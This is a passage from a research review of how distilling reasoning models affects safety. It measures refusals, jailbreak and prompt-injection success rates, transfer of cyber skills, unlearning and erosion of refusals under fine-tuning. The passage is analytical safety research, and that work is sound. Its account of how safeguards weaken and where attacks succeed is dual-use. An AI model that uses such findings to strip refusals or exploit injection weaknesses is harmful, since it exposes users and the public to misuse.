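On MITRE, R1 was far less safe than Llama, and the student's safety score fell about a quarter of the way from Llama's to R1's. This drop of 4.8 points is about 18 of the 377 requests and could be chance, since the sampling error of the difference is about three points. Llama already helped with nearly three quarters of these requests, so the student's score had little room to fall below Llama's.

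The Code Interpreter loss of 27 points is much too large to be due to chance. A ratio above one means that the student became less safe than R1. But the 6.4-point gap between them is only about twice the sampling error, so we can be confident only that the student lost at least roughly the whole difference between Llama and R1. R1's low score on this test seems to come from its reasoning training, because DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, scored 82.2. The student may have learned the same tendency to carry out technical tasks without considering their purpose, but damage from the fine-tuning itself would look the same in these scores.

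On AIR-Bench, R1 scores only 1.3 points below Llama, too small a gap for a useful ratio. The student scores 6.9 points below Llama, with a sampling error of about one point on more than 5,000 prompts. Copying R1's average level of safety would account for only 1.3 points of that drop. The rest must have another cause, such as fine-tuning on mathematics and code that weakened Llama's refusals, or training on traces from a checkpoint less safe than the finished R1. Zhou and colleagues favor the first explanation, citing earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning made a model less safe.

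The AIR-Bench average also combines changes in both directions. Llama was more than 20 points safer than the student in categories such as security risks and operational misuse, but the student was 11 points safer on hate and toxicity. Distillation changed which requests the model would answer, so the size of the overall drop depends on the mix of topics tested.

The student was no more willing than Llama to answer harmless questions. On 250 safe prompts from XSTest, which sound dangerous but aren't, Llama fully answered 96.8 percent and the student 94.8 percent. The difference of five prompts is too small to matter, but the results show that the student doesn't simply refuse less of everything.

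### Refusals in other distilled models

Other developers have distilled reasoning into instruct models with much worse results. Zhao and colleagues measured refusal rates on StrongREJECT, a set of plainly harmful requests, for the four students whose general abilities they also tested.

| Starting checkpoint | Student | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1 student Llama-70B | 95.63 | 89.17 |
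| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | OpenThinker-32B | 95.00 | 46.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1.1-32B | 95.00 | 49.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThinker-7B | 95.21 | 37.29 |

All three starting checkpoints refused about 95 percent of the requests. The R1 student's refusal rate fell by 6 points, while those of the other three students fell by between 46 and 58. These three students provide much stronger evidence than the R1 student that distillation can remove refusals from a safety-trained model, because their drops are far too large for sampling error and appear in two separate projects.

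One possible explanation for the difference is the training data. About a fifth of DeepSeek's samples were general material, which may have included some refusals. The OpenThinker models learned from roughly 114,000 reasoning problems in mathematics, code, science and puzzles, and s1.1 learned from only 1,000 problems, mostly in mathematics. Neither set was designed to teach refusals. If the difference in content is the cause, a modest share of ordinary chat data protects much of a student's safety training.

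The amount of data is a less likely cause, because the R1 student trained on about 800 times as many samples as s1.1 and kept far more of its refusals. But the R1 student is also more than twice the size of the 32-billion-parameter models, comes from Meta's model family rather than Alibaba's, and had the lowest learning rate of DeepSeek's six students. Any of these differences could have preserved its refusals, and four models are too few to separate their effects.

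Refusals also didn't fall in proportion to general ability. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions, s1.1-32B lost 40 points and OpenThinker-32B lost 23, yet s1.1-32B kept slightly more of its refusals than OpenThinker-32B did. Worse instruction following alone therefore doesn't explain the lost refusals. However, Zhao and colleagues counted only refusals, and the students may have given vague or harmless answers to some of the requests they didn't refuse.

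### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The 70-billion-parameter student resisted jailbreaks better than its starting checkpoint, Llama. Zhao and colleagues tested both with WildJailbreak, whose prompts hide a harmful request inside a story, a role or some other pretext. Llama refused 19.50 percent of the prompts and the student refused 28.25 percent. The scores come in steps of 0.05 points, which fits a set of 2,000 prompts, and a difference of almost nine points on a set that size is not due to chance. Distillation doesn't always have this effect. OpenThinker-32B refused 5.80 percent and s1.1-32B refused 4.90 percent, compared with 13.30 percent for the model they started from, while OpenThinker-7B refused 12.45 percent, slightly more than its starting model's 10.70 percent.

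Zhou and colleagues found the same improvement with 810 other jailbreak prompts, from the WildGuard set. They also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the model's input to override its instructions. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Attack | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1 student Llama-70B | R1 | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
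| WildGuard jailbreaks | 82.11 | 74.56 | 73.93 | 0.92 |
| Prompt injection, all cases | 25.09 | 39.04 | 40.23 | 0.92 |

Distillation moved the student close to R1 on both tests, closing nearly the same fraction of the gap on each. The student became safer against these jailbreaks, where R1 had been the safer model, and more vulnerable to prompt injection, where R1 had been the more vulnerable one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation consistently lowered the student's safety in all their tests, but their jailbreak scores contradict this. The pattern fits imitation of R1 better than general damage, which would be unlikely to improve the student's resistance to one kind of attack and leave it almost level with R1 on both.

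The ratio of 0.92 for jailbreaks is imprecise, because the same paper's rates of safe answers on WildGuard would give 0.71. Those rates imply that 71.3 percent of attacks succeeded against the student and 66.8 percent against R1. The student beats Llama on both sets of figures.

The student was more vulnerable than Llama to prompt injection, mostly because of direct attacks, in which the user types the overriding instruction. These attacks succeeded 15.80 percent of the time against Llama and 33.67 percent against the student. Indirect attacks, which hide the instruction in other material that the model reads, succeeded 58.18 percent of the time against both models. The student seems to have become more likely to follow the user's instructions, which could also help explain its poor result on the Code Interpreter test.

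When Zhao and colleagues forced the student to skip its reasoning, it refused 89.10 percent of the WildJailbreak prompts, about three times as many as before. So although Zhou and colleagues describe cases where the reasoning trace helped the student see through a pretext, reasoning can't account for the student's advantage over Llama. Fine-tuning must have changed how the model responds even without a trace. But skipping the reasoning also cut the student's MMLU-Pro score from 71.57 to 41.17, so some of these refusals may occur because the model is working badly.

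These improvements are also relative to a low baseline, and the student still failed to refuse more than 70 percent of WildJailbreak prompts. Jailbreak results also depend heavily on the set of attacks. WildGuard jailbreaks succeeded less often against R1 (73.93 percent) than against DeepSeek-V3 (84.57 percent), but on DeepSeek's own jailbreaks, R1 gave unsafe responses 85.9 percent of the time and V3 only 36.4 percent. A student tested on DeepSeek's templates might have looked much less safe than Llama.

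### The Chinese-language audit

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecommunications company China Unicom tested all six students in Chinese. They used CHiSafetyBench, which has multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content and open questions that a model should refuse or answer responsibly. They report that the students were on average 2.17 points less accurate at recognizing risks than the models before distillation, and that their refusal rate was 1.29 points lower. They attribute these losses to distillation.

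The comparison behind that conclusion uses the wrong models. Zhang and colleagues list an instruct model as the starting point of every student, but DeepSeek built five of the six from base models. Their largest drop in risk recognition, from 91.64 to 81.88 percent, is between Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a student that wasn't built from it, so it can't show that distillation removed any safety behavior.

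The comparison is valid for the 70-billion-parameter student. Zhang and colleagues don't list R1's overall scores separately, but they give one average for the six students and another for the students and R1 together, so R1's scores can be calculated from the two averages. The figures are percentages.

| Measure | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1 student Llama-70B | R1 (calculated) | Transfer ratio |
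|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks recognized | 87.43 | 82.58 | 71.4 | 0.30 |
| Refusals | 52.48 | 55.08 | 67.6 | 0.17 |
| Responsible replies | 50.32 | 53.78 | 67.2 | 0.21 |
| Harmful replies | 6.91 | 3.46 | 0.7 | 0.55 |

This is one of the few tests in which R1 refused clearly more than the student's starting checkpoint, and the student became somewhat safer. The student moved toward R1 on every measure, including risk recognition, where R1 was worse than Llama. The changes in refusals and responsible replies are small. The percentages are consistent with a set of 463 open questions, so the student refused 12 more questions than Llama, which is within sampling error. Harmful replies fell from 32 to 16, which is stronger evidence of a change, but the counts are still small.

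Better Chinese may explain part of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama had seen little Chinese text and that DeepSeek's data, much of it in Chinese, taught the student to understand the questions better. If so, the student may only be applying Llama's existing caution in Chinese, without having learned any new caution. Running the same test in English would help distinguish better language skills from greater caution.

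The overall scores again hide changes in opposite directions. The student's refusal rate fell from 25.89 to 19.80 percent on questions about discrimination, but rose from 72.18 to 81.20 percent on questions that violate social values, such as those promoting violence or pornography. Its recognition of risky content also fell most on discrimination, from 76.52 to 62.17 percent. In the English-language tests, by contrast, the student did better than Llama on hate and toxicity. The categories aren't identical, but the difference is a reason to doubt any claim that distillation weakens a particular kind of safety in all languages.

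### Results by student size

The six students trained on the same data, so comparing them roughly tests whether smaller models learn less of R1's safety behavior. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured harmful responses to direct HarmBench requests for the five smallest students. The table shows these results alongside those of the Chinese audit.

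| R1 student | HarmBench, harmful responses | Chinese audit, refusals | Chinese audit, harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 34.4 | 59.0 | 7.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 40.9 | 60.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama-8B | 41.6 | 59.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen-14B | 41.6 | 59.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-32B | 40.0 | 62.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-70B | Not tested | 55.1 | 3.5 |

Size made little difference to refusals. Among the five students built from base models, which ranged from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the refusal rate in Chinese stayed between 59 and 63 percent. Over the same range, their mathematics scores on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9 to 72.6. These studies didn't measure how often the base models refused before distillation, so the results don't show that the students learned all of their refusal behavior from R1.

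On the Chinese test, the rate of harmful responses fell from 7.1 to 0.9 percent as the Qwen students got larger, although refusals hardly changed. The larger students seem to have been better at giving harmless answers to sensitive questions. On HarmBench, the rate was flat from 7 billion parameters upward, and the smallest student had the lowest rate. That low rate is weak evidence of greater caution, because HarmBench consists mainly of requests for dangerous material, which a very small model may be unable to produce even when it does not refuse.

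Wu and colleagues conclude that larger students are more vulnerable. Some of the optimized attacks they tried support this, but the direct requests don't. The percentages correspond to a set of 320 prompts, so each score has a sampling error of nearly three points, and the four students from 7 to 32 billion parameters score within two points of one another on direct requests.

These HarmBench scores are not comparable with R1's because the two tests used different judges. The students appear safer than their teacher, since they gave harmful responses to about 40 percent of requests in this test, while R1's bare weights gave unsafe responses to 65 percent in DeepSeek's. DeepSeek tried a judge based on Llama-2-13B, found it unreliable and switched to GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues used HarmBench's standard classifier, which is built on Llama-2-13B.

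The judges also treated copyright requests differently. DeepSeek counted an attempt to write out song lyrics as unsafe, which lowered R1's score. The standard HarmBench method checks whether the output matches the protected text. Students with 7 billion or more parameters had no copyright violations under this method, probably because they couldn't recall the text accurately. An attempt to supply lyrics would therefore count as unsafe for R1 but harmless for a student that got the words wrong.

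### Why StrongREJECT scores for the same student conflict

StrongREJECT results for the 70-billion-parameter student differ by far more than sampling error can explain. Zhao and colleagues report that it refused 89 percent of requests, while another published test found that it responded harmfully to 62 percent. Counting refusals in one test and harmful answers in the other doesn't explain the gap, because a model that refuses 89 percent of requests can answer at most 11 percent harmfully. The two tests must have used different requests, run the student differently or judged its responses differently.

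Different prompts could produce the whole gap. Zhao and colleagues may have used StrongREJECT's 60-prompt short version and sampled eight answers to each prompt, since their percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 480 and the full set has 313 prompts. Other researchers use the name StrongREJECT for a scoring method and supply their own prompts. *FlagEval Findings Report*, for example, gives StrongREJECT scores for newly generated prompts and jailbreaks. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the student's refusal rate fell from 89 percent on plain requests to 28 percent on WildJailbreak, so a StrongREJECT test that included jailbreaks could easily yield 62 percent harmful responses.

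Measured safety also depends on the judge and the text it reads. In DeepSeek's HarmBench test of R1, hiding the reasoning trace from the judge raised the share of safe responses by 23 points, with no change to the model or the prompts. Zhou and colleagues found the student's traces less safe than its final answers on every benchmark where they compared the two, so a tester who grades the whole output will report more harm than one who grades only the answer.

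Thresholds can have a similar effect. StrongREJECT's own scoring method grades an answer on how specific and convincing it is, so a tester has to decide what grade counts as harmful. A tester who takes several answers to each request must also decide whether one bad answer is enough to count the request as a failure. Suppose a student refuses 89 percent of the time on average and the tester takes eight answers per request. If one answer that isn't a refusal is enough, the reported rate of harm could reach about 60 percent, even though the student's behavior is the same.

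The last difference is how long the student may reason. Zhao and colleagues found that the student's refusal rate rose from 89.17 to 99.17 percent when it skipped reasoning, and to 93.54 percent when a short summary replaced its trace. OpenThinker-32B's rate rose more, from 46.04 to 88.54 percent without reasoning. A limit on output length can lower the measured refusal rate if it cuts the student off before it refuses, because the judge then gets only an unfinished trace. The student's traces on StrongREJECT often ran to several hundred tokens, so a tight limit would cut off many of them.

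It is unclear from this evidence which of these causes produced the 62 percent. Differences measured within one set-up, such as the fall from 95.63 to 89.17 percent, are more dependable because the prompts, judge and limits are the same before and after distillation. Even that fall is uncertain if the test had only 60 distinct prompts. It amounts to 31 of 480 answers, and a few prompts on which the student consistently changed its response could account for all 31.

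### Later students

DeepSeek later distilled R1-0528 into an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, and by 2026 independent developers were releasing students distilled from closed models. None of the studies above tested these students. The closest evidence is FlagEval's result for R1-0528, which indicates that the 8-billion-parameter student also had a teacher with uneven safety. That is not enough to infer the student's harmful-response rate, because the older students were safer than R1 on some tests and less safe on others.

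Students of closed models would be more informative to test than another R1 student if their teachers refuse harmful requests more consistently than R1 does. To be useful, such a test would have to report how many refusals the training data contained. Otherwise, if a student answers harmful requests, readers can't tell whether it failed to learn its teacher's refusals or never saw any.

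## Training experiments on dangerous skills

It is hard to tell from the R1 students whether harmless training data can pass on a dangerous skill, because DeepSeek chose their data for other reasons and published only a summary of it. An experimenter who trains a student from scratch or from a known checkpoint can control the data. A teacher refuses only requests it recognizes as harmful, so if a student can also learn hacking or chemistry skills from ordinary programs and science answers, a developer could train it in those skills without triggering a refusal.

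### Imitation before reasoning traces

In 2023, student models seemed to gain little skill of any kind. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models fine-tuned to imitate proprietary ones such as ChatGPT. The students picked up style and persona and followed instructions better, but they fell short in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers who compared the answers had trouble seeing these differences. The paper concluded that a company could protect its lead by training a powerful base model, which imitators could not reproduce by copying its answers.

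If students still learned mainly to imitate a teacher's style, dangerous skills would be hard to copy, and a student might sound like an expert chemist without being one. But students trained on R1's outputs improved at competition mathematics, which showed that students can now copy some kinds of problem solving. One change was in the training text. A chat model's answer gives a conclusion and perhaps a short explanation, while a reasoning trace includes the intermediate steps, so a student trained on traces practices choosing the next step as well as stating the result.

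Comparing students from 2023 and 2025 can't show how much of the improvement came from the reasoning traces themselves, because the R1 students also started from newer and stronger checkpoints, and DeepSeek discarded reasoning samples that reached wrong answers.

Part of the 2023 result still holds, since the largest R1 student's MMLU-Pro score barely rose. The crowd workers' trouble is another reason to be cautious about the reward models that scored the same student's unsafe answers as more helpful.

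### OpenAI's cyber-transfer study

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, describes an internal study of how cyber skills pass from one model to another. OpenAI hides its models' exact reasoning from users, who see the final response, a summary of the reasoning and the model's interactions with tools, such as a command it runs and its output. The study tested how much more cyber skill a student model gains from this visible material plus the exact reasoning traces than from the visible material alone.

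Every training run began from the same pretrained student model. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish news report, OpenAI trained both versions of the student on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive security. It fine-tuned each version on a different kind of data, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

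Such data are harmless in purpose, but their content overlaps with that of an attack. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) notes that defensive and offensive security work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. For example, finding a flaw to repair it involves much of the same work as finding one to exploit. A student model trained on thousands of repairs and no attacks could therefore still get better at finding the flaws that attackers use.

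After fine-tuning, the student trained on exact traces usually scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks than the other student. Both learned from harmless tasks, so the first student's advantage must have come from the teacher's reasoning about those tasks. This is the study's best evidence that training on harmless data can transfer a risky skill.

Accounts of what happened after reinforcement learning differ:

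- O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, a post on a personal blog, reports that the student with exact traces did better after both stages, and mentions no conditions.
- Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, a news-agency report, says the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets". An inference budget is the amount of computation a model may use while it works on a task.
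- OKdiario reports that the student with exact traces stayed ahead only at the largest amount of computation tested, and that the other student won when there was less.

The second and third accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that the lead depended on how long the students could work. If so, O'Shei's version is too broad. Only OKdiario reports that the order reversed at lower budgets, so that claim is less certain than the rest.

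Differences in reasoning length could plausibly explain such a reversal. A student that imitates full traces probably learns to write long ones, and with a small budget it may run out of room before it finishes. A student that imitates summaries would reach its answer sooner. With a large budget, the first student would have room to finish, and its longer reasoning could improve its answers. None of the accounts reports a test of this explanation.

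The closest independent evidence comes from mathematics. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that after reinforcement learning, students gained about as much without a teacher's exact traces as with them. The students that went through both distillation and reinforcement learning had at most 3 billion weights, and none of the tests involved security, so the result may not carry over to larger models or to hacking. But it makes the shrinking lead reported in OpenAI's study more believable.

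Reinforcement learning may also have taught the students some of the skill. In almost all the comparisons in Javaheri and colleagues' mathematics study, it raised a student's accuracy more than distillation did, and the two together worked best. But when DeepSeek compared the methods on a 32-billion-parameter model, the student distilled from R1 beat the version trained by reinforcement learning alone. The main teacher in the mathematics study had only 14 billion parameters, far fewer than R1, so its students had less to learn from it. Either way, a student's final score on a cyber benchmark reflects both what it learned from the teacher and what it learned through reinforcement learning.

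According to OKdiario, OpenAI concluded that the results suggest protecting reasoning traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The results support this for attackers who can pay for the largest budget, who are probably the most worrying ones. If the reversal is real, the results don't support it at smaller budgets. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep its traces from competitors, so a test by someone without that interest would be stronger evidence.

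### What the study leaves open

The central comparison, between two distilled students, measures how much exact traces add to the visible outputs. It gives little information about how much the visible outputs add to the student's starting checkpoint, which matters more for judging the danger of ordinary access to a frontier model because any customer can collect visible outputs. If the student trained with summaries already closed most of the gap to its teacher, hiding the traces would provide little protection.

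None of the three press accounts gives a score for either student, the teacher or the starting checkpoint, so a transfer ratio can't be computed. They report that one student "usually" did better, but not by how much.

The accounts don't name the benchmarks. OpenAI has elsewhere reported that its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. In these exercises, the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. If the transfer study used similar tests, a higher score shows more skill at exercises with a known solution. An attack on a defended company also requires avoiding detection and working without any guarantee that a way in exists.

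No independent group appears to have replicated the study. Outsiders would struggle to do so because the comparison requires the exact traces that OpenAI hides. A group with an open teacher model, whose traces anyone can read, could run the same design and publish every score.

The accounts also mention no test of refusals. OpenAI warns that a distilled student can learn advanced skills "without inheriting the safeguards" of the original, but the reported results cover only the skills. A student can gain cyber skill and still refuse to help an attacker. To test for this, OpenAI would have had to ask both students for help with attacks, before and after training, and count how often they agreed.

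Evidence for transfer through harmless data extends beyond cybersecurity to chemistry. In January 2026, researchers reported that open models trained on a frontier model's harmless science answers improved on hazardous chemistry tasks.

### Teachers with a suppressed skill

The opposite experiment starts with a teacher whose outputs no longer show the skill. Unlearning trains a model to stop displaying unwanted knowledge while keeping the rest. It usually leaves the knowledge in the weights, and a short round of fine-tuning brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested whether a new student would acquire the hidden knowledge from such a teacher in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025).

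The researchers worked mainly with small models they had trained themselves, so they knew what was in each model's training data. For the language experiment, they trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the unwanted skill. For the arithmetic experiment, they trained a model on English text and on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, and treated multiplication and division as unwanted. In each experiment, they also trained a clean model on data without the unwanted material.

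Lee and colleagues first used the clean model as the teacher for two students. One student started from random weights and the other from the model that already had the unwanted skill. Both learned to match the teacher's probabilities almost perfectly, so their behavior looked the same. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both on the unwanted material for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The student that had started with the skill recovered it quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the clean model did.

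A perfectly clean teacher is rarely available, because making one requires finding and removing all the unwanted text before training. In the next experiment, the teacher was therefore a model that had the skill and had gone through unlearning. Lee and colleagues tried three ways of suppressing it:

- Gradient Difference trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly.
- Maximizing Entropy trains it to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it meets such text.
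- Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction on such text.

They then distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialized student of the same size, training the student to match the teacher's probabilities on unsorted pretraining text. This text still contained the unwanted material, which made up about half of the text in the language experiment. The student learned little from that material because probability matching copies the teacher's prediction and ignores the token that comes next in the text. Suppose the text contains "7 × 8 = 56". The original model might give 56 a probability of 0.95. A teacher suppressed with Maximizing Entropy gives 56 about the same probability as any other token, so a student that matches it learns nothing about the product, even though the answer is in the text.

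For all three methods and both skills, the new students relearned the unwanted skill more slowly than their teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as the clean model. The unlearning step needed labeled examples equal to less than 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

The weakest result came from a poorly suppressed teacher, which can pass on some of the skill it still shows. In the arithmetic experiment, Maximizing Entropy left a model that solved 80 percent of addition and subtraction problems and 1.3 percent of multiplication and division problems. RMU left one that solved 62 percent and 6.8 percent, and the student distilled from it was less resistant to relearning.

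### Partly fresh students

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it through distillation. They set the student's starting weights to

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where *θ* stands for a model's weights, *N* is random noise, *β* sets the strength of the noise and *α* sets how much of the original to replace. At *α* = 0 the student is an exact copy of the suppressed model. At *α* = 1 none of the original weights remain.

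They varied *α* from 0.1 to 0.8 and measured resistance to relearning as a share of the gap between the suppressed model and the clean one, similar to a transfer ratio. Replacing more of the original weights increased both resistance and the training needed to restore the student's other abilities. Replacing a fifth of the weights' values noticeably increased resistance for Korean, while arithmetic required at least 55 percent. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as the clean model did, and producing it took 60 to 80 percent of the computation needed to retrain from scratch. The steady increase in resistance is good evidence that the skill returns because some of it survives in the student's starting weights.

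The paper's test of hazardous knowledge used this partial method, so it doesn't show what a fresh student would learn. Lee and colleagues suppressed biology and cybersecurity knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion weights, and measured the effect with the WMDP questions. They then copied the suppressed model, shrank every weight in the copy by a quarter without adding noise, and distilled the suppressed model into the copy. When they tried seven ways of restoring the knowledge through fine-tuning, the distilled model resisted better than the model that had only been suppressed, for both subjects and both suppression methods.

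This lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, by 4.88 percent, and some existing methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too briefly, since the distillation data was only 0.015 percent of the size of Gemma's original training data. So the strong results come from Korean and arithmetic in small models, and the result for hazardous knowledge is more modest.

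Resistance to relearning also has limits, since even the clean model picked up the unwanted skill when Lee and colleagues trained it on the relevant material for long enough. An attacker with good data on a dangerous subject can teach it to a fresh student, as they could to any other model, but they can't take the shortcut of reviving knowledge that was already there.

### How both results can hold

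The experiments differ in what the teacher's outputs showed and in what the student knew before training.

| Experiment | Skill in the teacher's outputs? | Student's starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Yes, through defensive work | Pretrained | Exact traces usually raised scores after fine-tuning |
| Lee and colleagues, Korean and arithmetic | Little or none | Random | Slow relearning |
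| Lee and colleagues, same skills | None | Already had the skill | Fast relearning |
| Lee and colleagues, hazardous knowledge | Suppressed | Teacher's weights, shrunk by a quarter | Slower relearning than the teacher |

OpenAI's teacher had the cyber skill and used it on defensive tasks, while the suppressed teachers gave their students almost nothing to imitate. Refusal differs from suppression here because a teacher that refuses to write an attack still has knowledge of how software fails, and it uses that knowledge whenever someone asks it to fix a program.

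General skills are therefore hard to withhold. Debugging, code review and test writing all involve working out how data moves through a program, and examples of these tasks remain after a developer removes every attack from the training data. Specific facts are easier to withhold. English text contains almost no information about Korean vocabulary, and a student is unlikely to infer the exact conditions for one step of a dangerous procedure from unrelated science answers. If the teacher's outputs never include such a fact, the student has to get it from another source.

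Most dangerous tasks need both, and it isn't clear how cleanly a developer could separate them. Multiplication is easy to isolate, since anyone can tell a multiplication problem from an addition problem, but RMU still damaged the abilities that were meant to stay. Offensive and defensive security have much more in common, so suppressing offensive skill in the teacher would probably make it worse at defense, which customers would notice. Suppression looks more promising for narrow bodies of knowledge in biology or chemistry, although the January 2026 chemistry result suggests that a good part of the skill there is general too.

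The other difference, the student's starting weights, limits who benefits from suppressing knowledge in the teacher. An outsider who copies a frontier model will usually start from an open pretrained model, as DeepSeek did with its six students. That model may already contain much of the knowledge that the WMDP questions test. Suppressing this knowledge in the teacher would not remove it from the student, just as training on a clean teacher's outputs did not remove Korean from a student that had already learned it.

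Lee and colleagues' method also relies on probability matching, so it suits a laboratory that makes its own small models and is willing to train them from random or heavily damaged weights. If a student model already contains the dangerous facts and learns better reasoning from harmless data, the remaining protection in its weights is its tendency to refuse.

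## Training experiments on refusals

Distillation could weaken a student's refusals in two ways. The student may imitate a teacher that refuses less, or training on any new material may weaken them, regardless of its source. Comparing the released R1 students can't separate these causes, because only the largest began with safety training and R1's safety is uneven. An experimenter can separate them by training several copies of one instruct model and changing only the teacher, the data or the format from one copy to the next.

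### Distillation on harmless tasks

A model's refusals can weaken even without a teacher model. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. To show that distillation weakens refusals further, an experiment needs a control group given ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

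In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) compared distillation with a control in which students trained without a teacher. They used three teacher-student pairs of instruct models: Llama (8 billion and 3 billion weights), Gemma (9 billion and 2 billion) and Qwen (7 billion and 3 billion). The students trained on 11,435 everyday instructions with reference answers from Dolly, a public dataset. Training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and learns a small set of additional ones. In the distillation runs, half of the training loss came from the reference answers and half from matching the teacher's probabilities. The control runs used only the reference answers.

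Budathoki and colleagues also varied the prompt template, the fixed format that surrounds each message. The chat template used special markers to show where the user's turn ended and the model's began, while the plain template put the same instruction and answer under ordinary text headings. After training, they tested every student in the chat format because people normally use these models that way. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each student answered harmfully on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench, a test with 44 categories of unsafe request.

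| Student | Training format | SORRY-Bench: before | Fine-tuned | Distilled | HarmBench: before | Fine-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Plain | 26.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 29.8 |
| Llama | Chat | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma | Plain | 16.0 | 17.8 | 19.2 | 11.6 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Gemma | Chat | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen | Plain | 36.3 | 35.2 | 34.9 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
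| Qwen | Chat | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

(For Gemma fine-tuned on plain text, the paper prints a SORRY-Bench score of 28.71 in one place and 17.80 in another. The higher figure is identical to a Llama score in the same column, so it is probably a copying error.)

Distillation in the chat format made all three students less safe on both tests, by between 4 and 35 points. Gemma's harmful-response rate on SORRY-Bench more than tripled. The students still refused blunt requests. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions, no distilled student gave harmful answers more than 6 percent of the time.

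Distillation in the plain format did far less damage, except to the Llama student, whose HarmBench rate rose by nearly 18 points. There are reasons to distrust that figure. When Budathoki and colleagues repeated the run with the KL divergence in the other direction, the rate was 12.6, almost the same as before training. When they trained on equal parts plain and chat examples, it was 23.1, lower than with plain examples alone, even though chat examples otherwise made students less safe.

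Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a model's refusals depend partly on the chat markers, because its original safety training used them. Training on thousands of helpful answers that follow the same markers could then weaken the link between the markers and refusing. The researchers recommend distilling in the plain format and deploying in the chat format.

That advice has two drawbacks. Students learned much less from plain text. Gemma's score for similarity to the reference answers rose from 22.4 to 23.6, compared with 30.2 after chat-format distillation. Some of the damage also remained when the test used the plain format. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate in that format rose from 19.9 before training to 41.0 after plain-format distillation, and Qwen's rose from 44.9 to 57.7. Plain-format training therefore protects users of a service that enforces the chat format, but offers little protection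 once the weights are public, because anyone who runs the model can choose the format.

### Distillation compared with ordinary fine-tuning

In the chat format, distillation damaged refusals more than ordinary fine-tuning in three of the six comparisons and less in the other three. The largest difference by far was for Llama on HarmBench, where the distilled student's rate was 39.8 and the fine-tuned model's was 22.5. Reversing the KL divergence lowered the distilled student's rate to 26.6, which cut the difference from 17 points to 4. So this experiment provides little evidence that distillation harms refusals more than other training on harmless tasks does.

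The larger models also refused less after ordinary fine-tuning, so the loss of refusals is not limited to small students. In the chat format, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate rose from 12.1 to 46.4.

The design can't isolate the teacher's effect, because the distilled students also trained on the reference answers. The teachers may not have been good examples of safe behavior either. Budathoki and colleagues appear to have fine-tuned them on the task first. The Qwen teacher answered 38.8 percent of SORRY-Bench requests harmfully, slightly more than its student did before training, so a student that matched it perfectly would have become a little less safe.

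The experiment also gave the teacher and student different formats. The Gemma student's SORRY-Bench rate stayed between 16.9 and 18.3 when only one of them used the chat format, but reached 51.4 when both did. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause. But ordinary fine-tuning in the chat format, without a teacher, raised the rate to 53.2, so a teacher working from plain text seems to have protected the student. Matching the teacher's probabilities may have kept the student from moving as far toward the reference answers. The paper doesn't test that explanation, which would be worth testing because the protection involved no safety data.

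These losses are smaller than those of OpenThinker and s1.1, which were trained on reasoning traces. The tests and training methods differ too much to say whether training on reasoning traces weakens refusals more than training on short answers.

### Learning from a teacher that refuses

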